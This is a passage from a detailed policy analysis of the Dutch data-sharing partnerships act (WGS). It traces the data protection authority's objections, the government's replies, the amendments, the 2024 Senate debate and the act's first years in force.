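The AP also asked why the FEC, iCOV and the RIECs were needed in addition to the law against money laundering. That law already obliges banks to investigate customers and report unusual transactions. Prosecutors can also open an exploratory inquiry into a whole sector if there are indications that people in it are planning or committing serious crimes, but they rarely do. The three partnerships also overlap. According to the RIECs' annual report for 2020, every case had an element of money laundering. The AP concluded that the three partnerships would be unnecessary if the authorities applied the existing law properly.

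This is the weakest of the AP's objections. The money-laundering law makes banks report to one agency, and does not help a municipality, the police and the tax authority work together on the drug trade in their region. The minister answered that the three partnerships differ in aims, members and methods. The RIECs, for instance, work regionally, and iCOV holds no case meetings. The government's 2019 plan against money laundering, which the AP cited as an alternative, listed the WGS among its measures.

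The AP also asked for empirical evidence that each partnership achieves its aims. It had found signs that the RIECs achieved results, but no account of results for all four. The minister replied that existing practice had clearly shown the partnerships' added value, but he gave no figures in his letter. Nine years earlier, the ministry responsible for SyRI had also relied on confidence in a practice that nobody had properly measured.

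Both the AP and the Council of State had doubts about the ZVHs. The AP asked what they would add to the act on compulsory mental health care and a planned act on people with multiple problems. The minister replied that the care act regulates how the authorities impose treatment and limits data exchange to a few parties, while the planned act centres on the municipality's social tasks. The Council's objection was harder to answer. It wanted the government to justify including care cases in an act about crime and fraud, or to remove them. The minister argued that the ZVHs stop vulnerable people from sliding into crime or serious violence. That is a reason to have ZVHs, but it does not quite explain why the same act should cover both them and iCOV.

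### New partnerships by order in council

The AP got most of what it wanted on how much the act could leave to the government. Article 10 of the Dutch Constitution protects privacy and allows limits only "by or under" an act of parliament. The government may therefore work out details in an order, but the act has to contain the main elements. According to the AP, these include the precise purpose, the participants (especially private ones) and the categories of sensitive data. The bill left all of this to the government for future partnerships. Parliament's right to object afterwards gives it much less control than making the law itself.

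The government wanted flexibility. The AP answered that if the government had needed a fifth partnership, it would have put one in the bill. The AP said the government could gain experience with four and amend the act after the planned evaluation in five years.

The Council of State (Raad van State) was a little more lenient. In its *Verzoek om voorlichting met betrekking tot het wetsvoorstel Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* of 18 November 2021, it accepted a temporary order in urgent cases if the government introduced a bill at once. It said the Senate could either wait for a corrected text or pass the act on condition that a repair act followed. The minister chose the second option. He promised not to bring the articles on new partnerships into force and to propose an amendment restricting them to urgent cases. He said he did so in view of the Council's opinion, although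 the AP had been asking for parliament's full involvement since 2019.

### What people can find out

A citizen cannot check which data about him circulate in a partnership, where they end up or what consequences they have. The AP's legal objection concerned the exceptions to his rights over those data. The GDPR lets a national law restrict rights such as access to one's own data, but that law must specify the restriction. The government relied partly on Article 41 of the Dutch implementing act, which lets the organisation holding the data decide case by case whether to restrict these rights. The AP thought European law did not allow this and wanted the WGS to specify which rights lapse and when.

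The minister replied that existing legislation already contained the exceptions. Participants may delay informing someone if doing so would defeat the purpose of the processing, but must inform them once that risk has passed. This reply is reasonable on the duty to inform, but it does not address Article 41.

The AP's second objection was to the duty to supply data, which overrides many statutory duties of secrecy. It wanted the law to allow participants to supply data, not require them to. When a participant is legally required to share data, the person concerned has no right to object. Yet the government had cited that right when other advisers complained about weak legal protection. The minister kept the duty, arguing that cooperation should not be optional, and noted that participants may refuse for weighty reasons. This exception gives the agencies some discretion but does not protect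 the person whose data they share.

The two sides were closer on automated analysis. The AP wanted as much insight as possible into the models, criteria and databases. The bill already obliged partnerships to explain their indicators and underlying logic to the public, and the lower house had by then removed the exception that let them withhold this explanation for weighty reasons. The minister thought this was enough, but he also promised that partnerships would state, as far as possible, which information a result was based on. That statement goes to the participant or third party who receives the result, so the person the result is about may never see it.

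The AP also asked that data be deleted when an analysis finds nothing, as the Court had required for most passengers after they left Canada. The AP would allow old data to be used again only if new facts emerged. The minister intended to put both points in the decree, as far as they proved workable.

### Private parties and the police

In its explanatory memorandum, the government wrote that if a partnership exists to fight fraud, refusing a mortgage to "a mortgage fraudster" is a good outcome. The AP found this example telling.

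Suppose a bank takes part in the FEC, and the participants' combined data suggest that a customer lied on an earlier application. The FEC shares this with the bank, which rejects his next mortgage application. The AP asked who had established that he was a fraudster, if no court had finally convicted him. The FEC's result may be only a first suspicion, and the minister insisted that such "steering information" is not yet a suspicion in criminal law. The bank would then be acting on less than the police need to treat the man as a suspect. The minister pointed out that people have the usual legal protection against official decisions and prosecutions, but a bank's refusal is neither an official decision nor a prosecution. If the customer does not know about the FEC's analysis, he can hardly correct a mistake in it.

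As safeguards, the bank could not receive tax authority data, the staff it assigned to the partnership could not also do commercial work, and it could use the results only for purposes compatible with the FEC's. The last condition does not help the customer, because the government regarded the refusal as part of the purpose. The AP wanted an independent authority to check any third-party use of stored data beforehand. The minister offered stronger lawfulness committees, but their role remained advisory. He did not return to the mortgage example in his letter.

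The other dispute was about criminal investigation. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, the authorities must suspect an offence before they can demand data, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. In a partnership, the police and prosecutors take part and receive the results without making a demand. The AP called this a large expansion of their powers in practice. It cited a 2011 Utrecht District Court judgment that an agreement between investigative agencies could not replace a formal demand.

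The minister countered with a 2019 Supreme Court ruling about tax data that the police had received through a RIEC. Under that ruling, the police need neither a demand nor a suspicion when a statute provides a basis for sharing. The ruling is later than the Utrecht judgment and comes from a higher court, and the two are consistent because the Utrecht case concerned an agreement, not a statute. The minister was therefore right that the WGS left the rules on demands unchanged, but the AP was also right about the effect, because the WGS provides a statutory basis that makes a demand unnecessary.

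### The Council of State and the Institute for Human Rights

The Council of State (Raad van State) reviewed much the same text as the AP but judged it more favourably. It found that the bill now largely met the constitutional requirements for laws that restrict fundamental rights, and stressed that effective crime-fighting, like data protection, is part of the rule of law. It also held that the existing practice had no statutory basis at all. This is somewhat overstated, because the AP noted that participants mostly relied on separate laws for sharing data between two bodies.

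The two advisers also differed about what a law can achieve. The Council thought that broadly worded purposes were to some extent unavoidable and that much would depend on skilled staff applying the act carefully. The AP had written that good intentions are not the same as legal safeguards. Still, the Council said that nobody could predict with certainty how the European courts would judge the bill's proportionality.

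The Senate had also asked about discrimination. The Council explained that harm usually appears when an agency acts on a result, a step the WGS does not regulate, but may have an earlier cause. One possible cause is police data skewed towards heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, a problem similar to the one the coalition had raised about SyRI. According to the minister's summary of its June 2021 advice, the Institute for Human Rights wanted the lawfulness committees to examine such effects and to include experts in equal treatment. It also objected that citizens cannot see or check how agencies use partnership data in their decisions.

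The minister agreed that the committees should look for discrimination, but made no promise about the experts. He pointed out that the partnerships would not process data on nationality, race or ethnic origin. But the RIECs may process data on residence status, which can reveal that somebody is a foreigner. He also said that there were no concrete plans to let the FEC or the RIECs use automated analysis, so for now this risk lay mainly with iCOV.

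## What was changed, and what the first years of the WGS show

### From a framework act to four partnerships

The AP had its greatest success before the bill reached parliament, when the government replaced the framework act with a bill on four named partnerships. Under the consultation draft, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Conceptwetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS)*, the government would have set each partnership's purpose and its public and private members by order. The text sent to the Council of State in 2019, the Raad van State's *Wetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS)*, kept this design. The Council had also criticised the framework, so the change was not due to the AP alone.

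Municipalities thought the new bill was too narrow. In November 2020 their association, the VNG (2020), wrote to parliament together with the regional mayors. They feared that organisations the act did not name would stop sharing information altogether. They also objected that the RIECs could not use care data or exchange information with the ZVHs, which they considered necessary to tackle problems such as youth crime.

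They got part of what they wanted in Article 1.7 of the final act, the Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024). It lets a partnership pass results to another one that needs them, if the participants who supplied the personal data agree. Two partnerships may also exchange a person's name, contact details and citizen service number to find out whether both know of that person. The Senate cannot amend bills, so this clause probably dates from the bill's last weeks in the lower house.

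The AP advised the government to drop data exchange between the ZVHs and the other three partnerships. According to a response on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, the legislature kept it, but the BGS, the decree that sets out the act's details, lets the ZVHs exchange data only with the RIECs. The ZVHs therefore may not share data from care meetings with iCOV or the FEC. The act gives the RIECs no power to process health data, so a ZVH should not be able to send them any.

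### The amendments of December 2020

The Tweede Kamer passed the amended bill on 17 December 2020. One addition was a ban on algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check. The ban addresses the problem the judges had faced in the SyRI case.

The ban, however, applies only to "automated data analysis", which the act defines as those forms of analysis without human intervention that the government designates by order in council. If the government does not designate a technique, the ban does not cover it, and neither does the rule that a human must review a result before anyone receives it or the duty to explain the indicators to the public. The act also does not specify who must be able to check an algorithm, so a model might pass if a participant's own analysts understand it, even if the person it flags could not.

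The lower house also gave parliament more control over new participants. The government must show both houses a draft order at least four weeks before proceeding. After adopting the order, it must wait another four weeks, during which one-fifth of the members of either house (30 in the lower house or 15 in the senate) can demand an act of parliament instead. The opposition can therefore use this power without the governing parties.

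The government soon needed this procedure to add participants to iCOV and the FEC. It submitted the three relevant articles of the BGS on 18 December 2024. The lower house's justice committee asked questions, but neither house had demanded an act when the period ended on 11 February 2025, according to the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 24 februari 2025 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (2025).

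### New partnerships in urgent cases

In December 2021 Grapperhaus promised to restrict the power to create new partnerships by order. His successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, drafted the repair bill. Her draft originally let either house demand an act within four weeks of an emergency order. In July 2023 the Raad van State (2023) called this unnecessary, since a bill had to follow anyway, and warned that it could cause harmful delay. The minister removed the provision.

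The resulting amending act of 26 June 2024, published in the Staatsblad as *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), lets the government create a partnership by order only if it cannot wait for an act of parliament. The government must then submit a bill as soon as possible. If the bill becomes law, the new act replaces the order, but if either house rejects it, the government must withdraw the order immediately.

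This falls slightly short of the AP's wish to scrap the power. No new partnership can become permanent without parliament's consent, but an emergency partnership can start pooling data before parliament votes on it. The amending act does not define urgency, and the order has no expiry date if the bill stalls in parliament.

The amending act takes effect on a date set by royal decree. The government had promised not to bring the original, wider power into force until parliament accepted the limits.

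### What the act left to the decree

On the narrower objections, the AP had less success with the text of the act.

| The AP's objection | The act of June 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Processing should start only on a clear, objective signal | Criteria for FEC signals must follow by decree; the RIECs weigh listed factors; iCOV can start on a participant's request | Partly met |
| "Other serious forms of crime" is too vague a purpose for the FEC | Same wording | Left to the decree |
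| iCOV should not collect government claims or supervise markets | Both purposes remain | Rejected |
| The ZVHs should not follow contacts of contacts | Data on a person's direct circle still include that circle's own social contacts | Left to the decree |
| Participants should be free not to supply data | The duty remains, except for "weighty reasons" | Rejected |
| An independent authority should check use by third parties beforehand | A lawfulness committee set up by the participants does so | Partly met |
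| Partnerships should delete data when an analysis finds nothing | They must delete data they no longer need, and in principle all data after five years | Left to the decree |
| The public should get an explanation of automated analysis | Required without exceptions | Met |

The decree therefore matters a great deal, and the government can change it more easily than an act. Article 2.10 of the act, for example, lists all of iCOV's purposes together, without the restriction Grapperhaus had promised on the secondary ones.

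The BGS does make it easier for people to know which participant to contact when they want to use their data rights. Each partnership has one contact point, which it must name on its website. For iCOV this is the prosecution service, for a RIEC a mayor, and for a ZVH a mayor or municipal executive, according to the Staatsblad (2024). Still, someone who suspects that iCOV has looked into their wealth may hesitate to write to the prosecution service.

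### The AP's fourth advice

The AP advised on the draft BGS on 3 November 2023 and also commented again on the bill. Yeşilgöz summarised and answered the advice in a letter to the Tweede Kamer of 4 April 2024. By her account, the AP saw many meaningful improvements and found the whole much better thought out. It considered transparency and the ability to check the processing to be in order. This assessment is the best evidence that the government had kept many of its promises about the decree, although the AP added that much would depend on how strictly the partnerships applied the criteria for starting a case.

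The AP nevertheless asked the Senate not to pass the bill yet. It wanted an investigating judge, who also authorises house searches, to approve every planned processing operation in a partnership. A mayor or public prosecutor would apply for approval. The judge would then give a binding ruling on whether the plan met the legal criteria, which participants could share data and what data they could share.

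The AP's two reasons were that no participant has an interest in blocking an exchange its partners find useful, and that the lawfulness committee gives no independent judgment beforehand. It also thought that secretly pooling data about people who are not yet suspects affects them at least as much as a house search or a telephone tap.

Yeşilgöz rejected the proposal. Her first objection was that it was unworkable. iCOV handled about 16,000 requests a year, the RIECs about 1,300 cases and the FEC about 80 processing operations. Her ministry expected about 18,000 checks a year, according to an internal decision note, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Nadere memorie van antwoord WGS aan EK over reactie op advies AP* (2024). The judges would also have to learn administrative and data protection rules outside their normal work.

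This is a good argument against checking everything, but iCOV accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cases. A judge who reviewed only cases from the FEC and the RIECs would have fewer than 1,400 a year. The judge could also review iCOV's thematic reports, which Yeşilgöz admitted can have a greater impact. In her letter she addresses only the AP's proposal to check everything, so the workload figures do not rule out a narrower check.

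Her second argument was that the GDPR makes the participants responsible for their own processing, which the AP or a court can review afterwards, and that prior approval would blur that responsibility. The Council of State had made a similar point in 2019 against requiring the AP's permission for automated analysis. However, the GDPR allows national law to require a supervisor's permission before public bodies process data for a task in the public interest. Prior approval is therefore unusual but compatible with the GDPR. Review afterwards also works less well when the person concerned does not know about the processing. Yeşilgöz replied that participants must still inform people unless an exception applies, but exceptions are most likely to apply in the investigations where secrecy matters most.

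Her argument from criminal procedure is stronger. Investigating judges authorise intrusive ways of obtaining new information, while partnerships use information that participants already hold. A prosecutor may in principle demand data from third parties without a judge's permission, so it would be odd if he needed that permission to use the same data in a partnership. The AP could answer that the judge would be checking the combination of files, not the prosecutor's own data.

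Yeşilgöz also pointed out that the AP had not asked for a judicial check in its three earlier pieces of advice. The AP had asked for an independent check of use by third parties, but a judge's approval for every operation was a much larger demand. By November 2023, the bill had been before the Senate for nearly three years.

The AP wanted essential safeguards moved from the decree to the act, or at least a duty on the government to regulate them. It could hardly imagine a code of criminal procedure that gave the police a general power of arrest and let the government decide whether to add conditions. Yeşilgöz kept the system, because European law allows it and the criteria for starting a case might have to change as organised crime changes. She did adopt the AP's three mostly technical comments on the BGS. In response to one, she replaced a reference to the "history of registrations at the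 address" with objective criteria for data about someone's housing.

### The Senate debate

The Senate (Eerste Kamer) debated the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS) on 11 June 2024. Arie Griffioen, who spoke for the farmers' party BBB, repeated the government's argument that the partnerships were already sharing data, so voting the bill down would not stop them. As a recent example, he cited the military police, who wanted to join iCOV. A ministry letter of January 2024 reported that iCOV's participants unanimously refused to wait for the WGS before admitting them.

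Griffioen was still worried about the safeguards and feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which citizens suffered badly and nobody turned out to be responsible. As a compromise on the AP's advice, he asked the minister to add a prior check by an independent administrative body to the BGS. The check would apply to serious intrusions, such as large searches covering many people, but not to urgent cases or to simple name and address data. He agreed with the minister that a judge could not do the checking.

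He relied on a Supreme Court judgment of 5 April 2022. It requires a court or independent administrative body to approve a prosecutor's use of a power that seriously interferes with private life before it begins, except in urgent cases. The judgment supports the idea of a prior check, but it concerned a prosecutor's use of an investigative power. The AP and the minister disagreed about whether the same rule applies when agencies pool data they already hold.

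Senator Boris Dittrich of D66 asked whether the proposed check would slow the work down, and who would decide that a case was urgent. If the participants did, they could avoid the check by calling a case urgent. Griffioen answered that the BGS should define urgency and that the new body could work out the details. Senator Jeroen Recourt of GroenLinks-PvdA asked whether the check would not require a supplementary bill. Griffioen thought the decree was enough. A decree would have been quicker, but a later government could have removed the check without an act of parliament.

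Peter Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals asked whether the act should wait until the extra safeguards and the skilled staff on whom the Council of State relied were in place, so that the country would not discover another benefits scandal two years later. According to the Eerste Kamer record, Griffioen said that BBB was inclined to wait.

The Senate passed the bill within about a week, without the judicial check, and the king signed it on 19 June 2024. The act took effect more than eight months later, so the partnerships had some time to prepare.

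### The act in force

The government published the BGS in December 2024. The WGS and the BGS took effect on 1 March 2025, except for two provisions that followed on 1 July. Computable reported at the time that people would receive a notice as soon as organisations exchanged their data. This is too optimistic, because the duty to notify people has exceptions.

The public also had to ask for some of the background. On 7 July 2025 someone requested the data protection impact assessments for three laws, including the WGS. These assessments set out a plan's privacy risks and the measures against them. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid took four months to grant the request, and did so only in part, according to its *Besluit op uw Woo-verzoek over de wetgevings-DPIA’s van een drietal wetten* (2025).

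Parliament had also pressed for early evidence on how the act works. In January 2025, members of the Tweede Kamer (2025) asked why the full evaluation would come only after five years, when the first privacy audits were due after two. The minister answered that five years was the standard term. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (the Senate), he also noted that his predecessor had promised senators an implementation review after one year.

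The consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners carried out that review. The government sent it to the lower house on 20 November 2026 with a covering letter, which the parliamentary monitoring site 1848.nl lists as *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026). By then the act had been in force for more than twenty months, but the first privacy audits were not due until 2027.

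A review this early can examine whether agencies share data more easily, how much work the safeguards cause and whether the contact points and committees function. It is less suited to judging whether the partnerships reduce crime, because that takes longer to measure. The act should produce better evidence on that than SyRI did, because everyone who receives a result must report at least once a year on how useful it was and, if they took no action, explain why. The partnerships must publish this feedback in their annual reports unless doing so would seriously endanger their work.

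If a privacy audit finds a breach of the act, the partnership must have the failing points checked again within a year. Audits can show whether participants apply the starting criteria as strictly as the AP wanted, but the courts would have to decide whether the EU Charter requires an independent check before the data are pooled.
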